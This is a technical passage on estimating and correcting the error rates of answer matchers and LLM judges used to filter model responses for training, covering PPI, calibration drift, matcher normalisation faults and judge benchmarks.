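Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the pass rate without estimating ε or t. Developers label a random part of the pool and calculate how far the verifier's pass rate there exceeds the true correct rate. They subtract that difference from the pass rate of the unlabelled part:

α = p_new − (p_cal − α_cal)

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the labelled correct rate and uses the verdicts to adjust it:

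α = α_cal + λ(p_new − p_cal)

The weight λ is set to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the plain average of the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction has no such fallback and divides by t − ε however small that difference is.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on simulated pools of 2,000 responses, with 20, 100 or 200 labels. The simulations varied the share of correct responses from 10% to 90% and set the judge's recall and true-negative rate at 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. When both judge rates were 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

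Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair and a tenth of them labelled. The 90% Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, but an ordinary interval from the same 41 to 49 human labels would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges added little or no precision beyond what the labels gave.

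The two papers make different assumptions about the labels, which is why they seem to recommend opposite methods. Chen and colleagues draw the calibration set at random from the pool they want to measure. Under that condition, they prove that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. Lee and colleagues allow the labels to come from a pool with a different correct rate. In their simulation, the target pool was 50% correct, but the PPI formula gave 40% when the calibration pool was 25% correct and 60% when it was 75% correct. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when developers can label part of the new pool, and Rogan-Gladen is suitable only when they have to rely on old labels and have reason to think ε is stable.

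PPI++ doesn't improve the estimate of a verifier's precision if the verifier only accepts or rejects. Every accepted response has the same verdict, so the verdicts can't distinguish correct accepted responses from incorrect ones. The estimate is then the same as the one from hand-checking a sample of accepted responses. A judge with graded scores could do better, because the scores vary among accepted responses.

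### One calibration set for several models

Reusing one model's error rates for another saves labels, but it introduces a bias that more data can't remove. Suppose the new pool's true rates are t and ε, and the developer uses t′ and ε′ from another model. Rewritten in these symbols, Fiedler's formula for the resulting error in the correct rate is

bias = [ α(t − t′) + (1 − α)(ε − ε′) ] / (t′ − ε′)

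When the model is usually wrong, as on hard problems, the difference in ε gets most of the weight. If the judge is weak, the denominator amplifies the mismatch.

Fiedler simulated a comparison between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. At the largest gap, the correction with shared calibration was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ stayed comparatively stable with separate labels for each model.

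A test on real answers produced larger errors. Fiedler had two judges assess answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions, and used labels for Qwen's answers alone to correct both models' scores. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%, 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared calibration put Gemma's accuracy at 24.4%, 33 points behind Qwen's (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Calibrating on Gemma's own answers removed this mismatch, but J was so low that the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0 to 100%.

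Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing labels between them. Labels shouldn't be shared if J clearly differs, but sharing can still give wrong results when no clear difference is found. On mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction placed Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen when the two were practically equal.

Expert iteration raises the same problem because the model that generates the second batch has different weights from the one that generated the first. Reusing the first round's ε means applying one model's calibration to another.

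### How error rates drift with the generator

Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a judge whose ε rose from 0.32 to 0.83. That result comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 15 models as both generators and judges on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning problems. For each problem, the judges assessed up to eight responses from each generator, half of them correct where possible. They saw no reference answers and wrote out a check before giving each verdict.

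The rise in ε occurred in mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B judged solutions from Qwen3-32B instead of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so easier problems don't explain the rise. The pattern held for nearly all judges in all three subjects. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes, while stronger models tended to make an early error, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

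A drift of this size would make the correction badly misleading. Suppose the stronger model is right half the time and the judge accepts 95% of its correct responses (invented figures). With ε at 0.83, the judge accepts 89% of the pool, and precision is 53%. A developer who still used an ε of 0.32 would calculate a precision of 97%.

Recall varied mainly with problem difficulty. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges in this study rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% for the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct responses when their own solution was wrong. Changes in recall affect yield more than precision. In the example with a pass rate of 13%, lowering recall t from 0.9 to 0.51 raises the estimated correct rate from 9.4% to 17.4%, but precision only from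 65% to 68%. Zhou and colleagues found no clear trend in ε with difficulty, so reusing ε across easy and hard problems from one model is less risky than reusing it across models.

These results are limited evidence about expert iteration. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ from each other far more than a model differs from itself after one round of fine-tuning, and Zhou and colleagues did not train any of the generators. Gupta and Joshi treat drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer, because the main evidence comes from judges without one. An answer matcher ignores the argument, so a more persuasive wrong argument shouldn't help a response pass. Its ε can still change if the new problems have different types of answers.

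Training on filtered data could also raise ε without making the model stronger. In the earlier example with an ε of 5%, plausible errors made up one-sixth of the wrong responses but two-thirds of those the judge accepted. Fine-tuning on the accepted responses would therefore teach the model to make a much higher proportion of plausible errors than before.

### When to re-audit

The pass rate alone can't show whether a new round needs another audit. Suppose it rises from 13% to 20%. If ε is still 0.05, the model has improved and precision has risen from 65% to 79%. But the pass rate could rise by the same amount if the model is no better and its errors now pass 12.7% of the time. Precision would then have fallen to 42%.

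When the verifier is a judge, developers should check a sample of accepted responses in every round, after filtering and before fine-tuning. A small sample is enough to detect a large change. If the old error rates predict a precision of 65%, a developer could label 40 accepted responses and investigate if 20 or fewer are correct. This rule would give a false alarm less than 5% of the time if precision were still 65%, and would catch a fall to 42% about 88% of the time. Detecting the underlying rise in ε from 5% to 8% directly, with 80% power, would take roughly 480 labelled wrong responses, even if the old rate were known exactly.

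If the fresh labels disagree with the prediction, developers should use the fresh estimate and label rejected responses too, so that they can recalculate ε and t. They also need to recalibrate fully when they switch to a different base model or add a new source of problems. Crayton treats any change to the judge, the prompts or the mix of models as a new validation problem. If only the judge changes, developers can run the new one on the old labelled responses and calculate its error rates without new labels, but those rates apply only to the model that wrote the responses.

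Developers can reasonably audit an answer matcher less often when the problem set is fixed. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. In expert iteration, the first re-audit should come before training on the second batch, because that batch is the first generated by a model trained on the verifier's mistakes. If precision on that batch matches the prediction, developers can wait longer before the next check, as long as the problems and the matcher stay the same.

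## Answer matchers: errors in extraction, normalisation and equivalence

An answer matcher is ordinary code, so developers can test it on strings before the model generates any responses. An error in any of its three steps (extraction, normalisation and comparison) can make it reject a correct response or accept a wrong one.

### Extraction

The matcher has to find one answer in a text that may contain dozens of numbers. Many pipelines tell the model to put its answer in LaTeX's `\boxed{}`. A matcher that looks only there will reject a response that ends "The answer is 1/2", even if the reference answer is 1/2.

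Fallback rules recover such answers, but they also introduce errors. Chaudhry's matcher, for example, falls back on an integer anywhere in the response. If the reference answer is 12 and the response breaks off at "that leaves 12 cases to check", such a fallback could accept the response even though the model never gave an answer.

Responses with several candidate answers can cause both false positives and false negatives. If a response boxes 3 and later boxes 5, a matcher that accepts any matching box will pass it whether the reference is 3 or 5. A matcher that checks only the last box avoids this, but it rejects a correct response that puts the two solutions 1 and 3 in separate boxes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

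### Normalisation

Normalisation removes differences that don't affect meaning, such as spaces and LaTeX sizing commands. If it removes too little, the matcher rejects correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found that Math-Verify, a widely used matching library from Hugging Face, accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

If normalisation removes too much, different answers become identical. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the false rejections of a rule-based matcher into 31 types, and the left-hand column below uses examples from that paper. For each example, the other two columns show a simple rule that would fix it and an invented wrong answer that the rule would also accept.

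| Correct answer that a strict matcher rejects | Rule that would accept it | Wrong answer that the rule also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| "18.8" for "18.8°" | Delete units | "5 cm" for "5 m" |
| "3,14" for "3.14" | Read a comma as a decimal point | "1,3" (two solutions) for "1.3" |
| "{(1,2), (3,4)}" for "(1,2), (3,4)" | Delete brackets | "[1,2]" for the open interval "(1,2)" |
| "(9,3),(6,3),(54,5),(9,5)" for "(6,3),(9,3),(9,5),(54,5)" | Ignore the order of the numbers | "(3,6),(3,9),(5,9),(5,54)" for the same reference |
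| "1.3%" for "1.27%" | Round to two significant figures | "1.34%" for "1.27%" |

A better parser can avoid most of these trade-offs, for instance by comparing the pairs as a set while keeping the order inside each pair. But parsing cannot determine how much precision the problem required, so the developer has to set a rounding convention to decide whether "1.3%" is correct.

### Comparison as text, expression or number

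Comparing text works well for multiple-choice letters and integers, but it fails when a correct answer is written in a different form from the reference. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a probability problem with the reference answer 448/15625. The matcher rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, which is exactly equal. Looser text rules can accept wrong answers. For example, a rule that searches the answer for the reference string would accept "not odd" when the reference is "odd".

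Symbolic comparison uses a computer algebra system, such as the Python library SymPy, to check whether two expressions are mathematically equal. It can recognise that 1/∛4 equals 2^(−2/3), but it can miss equalities that depend on notation or context. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, show a matcher rejecting n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 because the reference used the combinatorial symbol C_n^4, and rejecting 45° because the reference was π/4. Symbolic comparison also accepts some answers that don't do what the problem asks. If a problem says to factorise x² − 5x + 6, a response that repeats the expression unchanged would be accepted because it equals the reference (x − 2)(x − 3).

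Numeric comparison needs a tolerance, since a decimal is often an approximation. One of the matchers that Xin tested tries exact text first, then numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then SymPy. Its numeric step accepts an answer a for a reference r when

|a − r| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |r|

For an answer that is off by one, the left-hand side is 1, so the matcher accepts the answer when |r| ≥ 10,000. If the reference is 9,999, the allowed difference is 0.9999, and the matcher rejects 10,000. If the reference is 10,000, the allowed difference is exactly 1, and the matcher accepts 10,001. The allowed difference grows with the reference. At 123,456 it is 12.3, so the matcher accepts 24 wrong integers, and at one million it accepts 200.

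Xin's results show this step. The matcher rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers to references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 to references of 10,000 or more. The other three matchers in the test rejected every off-by-one answer. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% is therefore the share of references in Xin's sample that are 10,000 or more. The rate would be zero on a problem set whose answers are all below 1,000, and could be close to 100% on one full of large counts.

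The same tolerance is too strict for ordinary rounding. It accepts 85.71 for 600/7 but rejects 3.14 for π, which is off by about 0.05%. Developers can avoid the worst of these errors by requiring an exact match whenever the reference is an integer.

### Certified rewriting

Xin found the threshold without human labels, by rewriting reference answers according to fixed rules. Some rules preserve the meaning by construction, such as changing `\frac` to `\dfrac`, which only affects the fraction's displayed size. If a matcher rejects such a rewrite, the rejection is certainly false. Other rules change the meaning, such as adding one to an integer, so a matcher that accepts the result has certainly made a false acceptance. Because the rule determines the correct verdict, developers can generate as many test cases as they like.

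Xin applied 43 rules to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four matchers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, and the fourth was the three-step matcher with the faulty tolerance. The table shows the results for meaning-preserving rewrites.

| Matcher | Rewrites | Accepted | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of those with a verdict |
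|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Three-step matcher | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The counts differ because Xin scored each matcher only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle. For example, the string normaliser rejected every boxed answer, but it is designed to run after another program has removed the box, so Xin reported those rejections without counting them as errors. Part of the 41-point spread may therefore come from differences in the mix of tests. The spread also depends on the 2,000 reference answers that Xin created to cover rare forms. On the remaining answers, which came from existing datasets, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the three-step matcher moved slightly ahead of the string normaliser.

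Trivial problems with whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false rejections by Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration. Stripping stray full stops and line breaks before the comparison would raise the configuration's acceptance rate from 79.9% to about 98.6% if it removed all of those failures.

The fourth column of the table shows what Xin calls coverage, the share of inputs on which the matcher returns any verdict. The three-step matcher accepted every rewrite on which it returned a verdict. All its failures were crashes, timeouts or parsing errors, and it returned no verdict on any of the sets or unreduced fractions in the test. A filter discards a response whether the matcher rejects it or returns no verdict, but a developer who sees only the 87.3% might rewrite the comparison rules when the problem is in the parser.

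Coverage matters even more in tests for false acceptances. A matcher that crashes on every set would show a false-positive rate of 0% on sets, although it has never compared one. If developers later fix the parser, the matcher will begin to accept sets, and the earlier 0% does not predict how many of those acceptances will be wrong. *AutoVerifier* (2026) reports low coverage in a control experiment that used a few strict rules, such as exact numeric equality, and left every other case to a judge. The rules were right on 96.41% of the cases they decided, but they decided only 502 of 8,295.

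Certified rewriting can show that a matcher has a fault and what triggers it. It can't give the matcher's ε or t on a model's outputs, because real responses don't contain each kind of rewrite equally often. Xin makes this point about benchmark scores, and it applies to filters too. The most frequent failure in Xin's test, caused by a trailing full stop, may be rare in a pipeline that reads boxed answers, because the full stop usually comes after the box's closing brace and extraction would drop it.

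Developers can find out how much a fault matters by counting how often its trigger appears in the filter's log. For the tolerance fault, they would list the accepted responses whose answer is an integer different from the reference. More generally, they can separate the accepted responses whose answer is identical to the reference from those that passed only through a tolerance or a symbolic check. The second group is usually smaller and contains nearly all the comparison errors, so it is a good group to sample heavily when checking by hand.

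Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, tested a verifier used to select an agent's attempts for fine-tuning data. The verifier compares the output of a program written by the agent with the output of existing scientific software. They set its tolerances using 35,873 constructed cases, including outputs close to a numerical tolerance. They then froze the verifier and compared it with a blinded human review of 100 valid and 100 invalid cases. It accepted two of the invalid cases and rejected two of the valid ones, so the false-positive and false-negative rates were both 2.0%, each with a Wilson interval from about 0.6% to 7.0%. Despite the large number of constructed cases, the uncertainty in these rates depended on the 200 human labels.

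### Matchers on real responses

Huang and colleagues tested three matchers on language model outputs. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets used in reinforcement learning and collected 8,000 responses from four models, 2,000 per dataset. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing its answer with the reference. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including 200 from a general-science dataset, with high agreement (Cohen's κ = 0.93).

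The table gives the recall t of each matcher on responses from the strongest of the four models, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The VERL matcher mainly compares strings, while the other two can parse LaTeX.

| Matcher | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
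| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Huang and colleagues summarise these results as an average recall of 86%, but that figure fits only the VERL matcher. The two matchers that parse LaTeX average 92% and 93%. Among the mathematics datasets, all three did worst on Skywork-OR1, which is the hardest, and they did much worse on general science than on mathematics. Recall also fell as the generating model became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the complicated problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers are the hardest to match.

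They report precision above 99% for all three matchers on mathematics, although their detailed results include one exception, 98.8% for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1. These figures come from a strong model, and precision depends on the share of correct responses in the pool. If 60% of the responses in that test were correct (an assumed figure), a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 87.7% would imply an ε of about 1.6%. With the same error rates on a pool where only 5% of responses are correct, the matcher's precision would be 74%.

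Cai and colleagues tested a rule-based matcher on 500 responses that a seven-billion-parameter model gave to MATH problems, and found no false acceptances and 52 false rejections. Both counts are out of all 500 responses, so they don't give ε or t directly. The rule of three puts the share of responses that are both wrong and accepted below about 0.6%. If 150 of the responses were wrong, ε could still be as high as 2%.

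#### Audits of rejected responses

Xu and colleagues examined only responses that the matcher had rejected. They drew four responses from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model to each problem in Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A matcher called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 of the responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models reviewed each rejected response, and Xu and colleagues counted it as correct only if both judged it correct. They found 87,000 correct responses, or 38.5% of those rejected. Of 200 of these checked by hand, 199 were correct.

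The 38.5% figure is the share of rejected responses that are correct, called m in the earlier formula for combining labelled samples. It is easy to misread as a false-negative rate, and the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all generated responses. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If the matcher accepted roughly 774,000 of them, it rejected about 226,000, of which 38.5%, or about 87,000, were correct. If nearly all the accepted responses were also correct, recall was roughly 774/(774 + 87), or 90%, which is in line with Huang and colleagues' results.

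The audit required both models to agree, so it probably missed some correct responses, which would lower its count of false rejections. The hand check couldn't reveal these misses because it covered only responses that both models had accepted. But Xu and colleagues' standard for correctness was lenient, allowing "1.3%" for "1.27%", and a developer who demands more precision would count fewer false rejections.

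Recall outside mathematics can be much lower. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, in subjects including physics, chemistry and finance. A matcher based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them, while a small judge trained for the task accepted 78.7%. Lists and free text caused the most trouble. In one example, the matcher rejected 4.9 N·m when the reference was 4.9 J, which is the same amount of energy.

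This comparison measures recall alone. The sample contained no answers that Gemini had judged wrong, so a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The judge was also trained on Gemini's verdicts, which favours it in a test of agreement with Gemini. Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 47% for Math-Verify on WebInstruct-Verified, Ma and colleagues' problem collection. The two studies used different responses and labels, and possibly different settings. Settings alone can change many verdicts, since the two configurations of Math-Verify in Xin's test disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

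Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, looked at answers such as matrices, intervals and piecewise functions. They gathered 168 cases in which Math-Verify and a judge, OpenAI's o3, disagreed, and human reviewers found the judge right in 94.05% of them. The test left out cases where the two agreed, so it doesn't give an error rate for either, but it suggests that a matcher's rejections deserve little trust when answers are complicated.

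### How false rejections change the kept set

Lower recall has little effect on precision, but it changes which problems the filter keeps. Huang and colleagues measured Math-Verify's recall at 0.93 on mathematics and 0.47 on general science. If the correct responses in a pool were split evenly between the two subjects, science would supply only about a third of the correct responses that pass. Within mathematics, plain numbers also pass more easily than intervals, sets or answers containing words.

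If the matcher can't parse the form that a problem's answer normally takes, it rejects every correct response. The problem then contributes nothing to training and looks like one that the model can't solve. Xu and colleagues saw this early in a reinforcement-learning run with eight responses per problem. The matcher marked every response wrong for half of the problems, but language models that reviewed the same responses did so for only 35%. Drawing more samples for the other 15% of problems would waste all the extra computation.

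Developers often introduce the same bias before the filter runs, by choosing problems whose answers are easy to check. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the answers in widely used reinforcement-learning datasets are mostly short, such as numbers and multiple-choice options.

Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that false rejections affect the trained model. Using reinforcement learning and the same matcher, they trained one copy of a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers and another on 5,000 Big-Math problems that had produced false rejections. On a test of 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, the first model scored 53.0% and the second 58.6%. When a small judge reviewed the matcher's rejections during training on the Big-Math problems, the score rose to 68.7%. On MATH, the three models scored within about one point of each other.

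The difference between the first two scores is weak evidence because each score has a standard error of about three points on the 250 test problems, and half of those problems came from Big-Math, the source of the second model's training data. The gain from reviewing rejections is larger and comes from comparing models trained on the same problems.

### Wrong reference answers

Every test so far relies on the reference answer being correct. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15 but the stored reference is 12. A perfect matcher will accept every response that gives 12 and reject every response that gives 15. Certified rewriting would not detect the error, because the matcher compares answers with the reference correctly, accepting "12.0" and rejecting "13", and the test never uses the problem itself.

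Huang and colleagues' precision figures have the same limitation. GPT-4o and the human annotators judged whether each answer agreed with the reference, so a response that reproduced a wrong reference counted as correct. A precision of 99% in their study therefore means 99% of accepted answers agreed with the reference. A reference can also be incomplete. If an equation has the solutions 3 and −3 but the reference lists only 3, the matcher accepts a response that misses a solution and rejects one that gives both.

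Estimates of how often references are wrong vary widely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that built a set of incorrect labels from a model's supposedly wrong answers. On inspection, 16.4% of those answers were correct and had been marked wrong because the references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. They also cite a sample of database-query problems in which 62% had annotation errors. Both figures are large compared with the 1% of accepted answers that a good matcher gets wrong, but neither is the share of wrong references in a typical mathematics dataset.

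A small share of wrong references can cause most of the errors in a filtered set. Suppose 2% of references are wrong, and on those problems 30% of the model's responses repeat the reference's mistake. The matcher has a recall of 0.9 and makes no false acceptances of its own. The table shows what it accepts from 10,000 responses for different levels of model accuracy on the other 98% of problems.

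| | Model right 40% of the time | Model right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 3,528 | 441 |
| Accepted because the reference is wrong | 54 | 54 |
| False discovery rate | 1.5% | 10.9% |

Both columns have the same number of accepted errors, but for the harder pool these errors make up more than a tenth of the training set.

Ma and colleagues removed every question on which all eight trial solutions failed, partly to get rid of faulty questions. This filter removes questions whose wrong reference answer matched none of the solutions, but these do little harm in rejection sampling because the matcher accepts no responses to them. It keeps the harmful questions, whose wrong reference answer some responses do match.

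Developers can look for wrong reference answers by listing the problems where most responses agree on one answer and only a minority match the reference, then having an expert solve those problems without seeing the reference. This catches a problem whose reference is wrongly 12 if the model usually answers 15 and sometimes 12. It misses problems on which the model usually makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the reference. Those problems have high pass rates and look easy, so only a rater who solves a random sample of accepted problems from scratch is likely to find them.

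## Judges as filters: measured precision and the effect of a second stage

A judge can recognise equivalent answers that a matcher's rules miss, but it usually accepts more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that judges lean towards accepting. They cite a language-model judge that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on 500 MATH responses, in the same experiment by Cai and colleagues in which a matcher accepted no wrong answers. If these percentages are shares of all 500 responses, as the matcher's were, the judge was wrong about half the time and its ε was well above 33.6%.

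### What the judge sees and returns

A judge's prompt can include the problem, the reference answer, and either the whole response or only the extracted final answer. If the prompt includes a reference answer, the judge mainly has to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Zhou and colleagues' judges had no reference answer, so they had to work out whether each response was right.

The problem statement helps a judge because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on context. For example, "45" equals π/4 only if the problem asks for an angle in degrees. Huang and colleagues included the problem for judges trained as verifiers but left it out for off-the-shelf judges, to stop them from overthinking. The prompt may therefore explain part of the difference they found between the two groups.

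A judge that reads the whole response can find an answer that the extraction step would miss. It can also accept a wrong answer, for instance when a response derives the correct answer, 12, but gives 21 as its final answer. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled such responses as wrong. The most accurate trained judge in that study did slightly better overall with whole responses (91.0% accuracy) than with extracted answers (89.1%).

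The limit on the judge's output length matters more. When Li, Li and colleagues allowed only eight tokens (words or pieces of words), the judges that reason before answering returned no valid verdicts. A filter with this setting would reject everything, so developers should count invalid verdicts separately from rejections.

### Choosing a cut-off

For a judge that returns a score, the table shows how a stricter cut-off could change the filter's precision (invented error rates).

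| Cut-off | Recall (t) | False-positive rate (ε) | Precision at α = 0.4 | Precision at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 86% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 98% | 76% |

On the easier pool, raising the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.99 gains three points of precision but loses almost a third of the correct responses. On the harder pool, the same change gains 16 points, so a developer might reasonably use different cut-offs for easy and hard problems.

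*xVerify* (Chen, Yu et al., 2025) calls thresholding unreliable because most scoring judges were not trained to make yes-or-no decisions. A score of 0.9 from such a judge doesn't mean 90% of responses with that score are correct. The developer can still use labelled responses to choose a cut-off, but should measure ε and t on a separate labelled set. The cut-off that looks best on one sample does so partly by chance, so its error rates on that sample are too low.

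Some scoring judges err towards rejection. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers made the wrong responses in that test by corrupting correct ones, so the reward model's false-positive rate could be higher on mistakes that models make naturally.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Judges that write out their reasoning cost more to run, and the accuracy gain is small when a reference answer is available. Chen, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without written reasoning on 6,122 responses. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% and the cost from $13.09 to $20.15. On a second set of 6,468 responses, from benchmarks not in the first set, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.9%.

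They also trained their own judges, called xVerify, to return a verdict without reasoning. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, was 96.9% accurate on the first set and 95.5% on the second. GPT-4o drafted the labels in both sets and people checked every one, but the drafting may still favour GPT-4o and judges trained on its labels.

High overall accuracy can hide weaker results on mathematics. On the mathematics problems in the second set, GPT-4o answering directly was 94.8% accurate, but its F1 score was 87.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so at least one of the two was no higher than 87.9%. The smallest xVerify model had an accuracy of 91.9% and an F1 score of 80.0%. Accuracy was higher than F1 because most of the responses to these problems were wrong and easy to reject.

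### Judges on the responses a matcher rejects

Huang and colleagues tested judges on the responses that a hybrid verifier would send them. They took responses from the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in their matcher study and kept only those that Math-Verify did not accept. The table averages the results over four mathematics datasets.

| Judge | Parameters | Precision | Recall | Implied ε |
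|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 0.17 | 0.44 | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.66 | 0.54 | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 0.68 | 0.49 | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.51 | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 0.79 | 0.59 | 3.2% |
| xVerify | 0.5 billion | 0.79 | 0.62 | 3.4% |
| xVerify | 3 billion | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.8% |
| General-Verifier | 1.5 billion | 0.90 | 0.86 | 2.0% |

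The first row shows what the pool contained. A judge that guesses at random has a precision close to the share of correct responses, so only about 17% of this pool was correct. That share makes it possible to calculate the last column, which Huang and colleagues do not report:

ε = t · α(1 − π) / [ π(1 − α) ]

The seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge accepted about 3% of wrong responses, but 21% of the responses it accepted were wrong, because wrong responses outnumbered correct ones by about five to one.

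The last three judges in the table were trained as verifiers. General-Verifier, which Ma and colleagues trained for their multi-subject problem collection, writes out its reasoning, while xVerify doesn't. The best judge that writes out its reasoning and the best that doesn't both had a precision of 0.90, so written reasoning was not necessary for high precision on these ordinary responses. This may not hold for inputs built to fool a judge.

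### The same judges on VerifyBench

Li, Li and colleagues collected 3,989 university-level and competition problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered each one, in 4,553 tokens on average, and experts labelled the responses. The table gives mathematics results for judges that read the whole response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens. The ε column is again calculated, on the assumption that 36% of the mathematics responses were correct, which fits the published recalls.

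| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 8 billion | 81.6% | 55.8% | 4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 85.4% | 80.1% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 64.7% | 74.6% | 41% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5 billion | 68.8% | 88.1% | 42% |

General-Verifier had the best recall and joint-best precision in Huang and colleagues' test, with an implied ε of 2%. In Li, Li and colleagues' test, it accepted about 42% of wrong responses. The DeepSeek judge's rate was about 3% in the first test and 41% in the second. The two tests differ in almost everything that could matter, including the problems, the model that wrote the responses, the prompt and the source of the labels. Li, Li and colleagues used xVerify's prompt for every judge, which may have hurt models trained on a different prompt. Their judges also read long arguments, while Huang and colleagues' judges saw only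 the extracted answer.

xVerify kept a low ε but rejected nearly half of the correct mathematics responses, although its developers had reported accuracy above 95% on their own test sets. The recalls for the smallest and largest xVerify models also appear to have changed places between two of the *VerifyBench* tables, which is why the 8-billion-parameter version appears here.

The benchmarks can help to shortlist judges, but neither gives an ε that a developer can use for a new filter.

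### Stronger judges and harder tasks

Stronger models do well at comparing complicated answers with a reference. Aggarwal and colleagues collected disagreements between o3 and Math-Verify in Principia VerifyBench, and o3 was right in 94% of them (Wilson interval 89% to 97%). If o3 had accepted the answer in every disagreement, 94% would also be its precision as a second stage, well above the small DeepSeek judge's 79%. However, Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how many of the answers o3 accepted.

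*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested newer models on a harder task, deciding whether a proof in advanced mathematics is valid.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (t) | Invalid proofs accepted (ε) | Precision if 40% of proofs are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 26.7% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 51% |

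Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof, but as a filter it would raise the share of valid proofs only from 40% to 51%. More reasoning did not lower GPT-5.5's false-positive rate, which was 26.2% at a lower reasoning setting. These rates shouldn't be applied to final answers, which are easier to check against a reference. But they show that a developer who replaces an older judge with a frontier model still has to measure ε.

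### Adding a judge after a matcher

The second stage of a hybrid verifier can only add responses to those the matcher accepted. Recall rises, but so does the false-positive rate:

t_hybrid = t_matcher + (1 − t_matcher) · t_judge

ε_hybrid = ε_matcher + (1 − ε_matcher) · ε_judge

The judge's two rates have to come from responses that the matcher rejected, because those are the only ones it sees.

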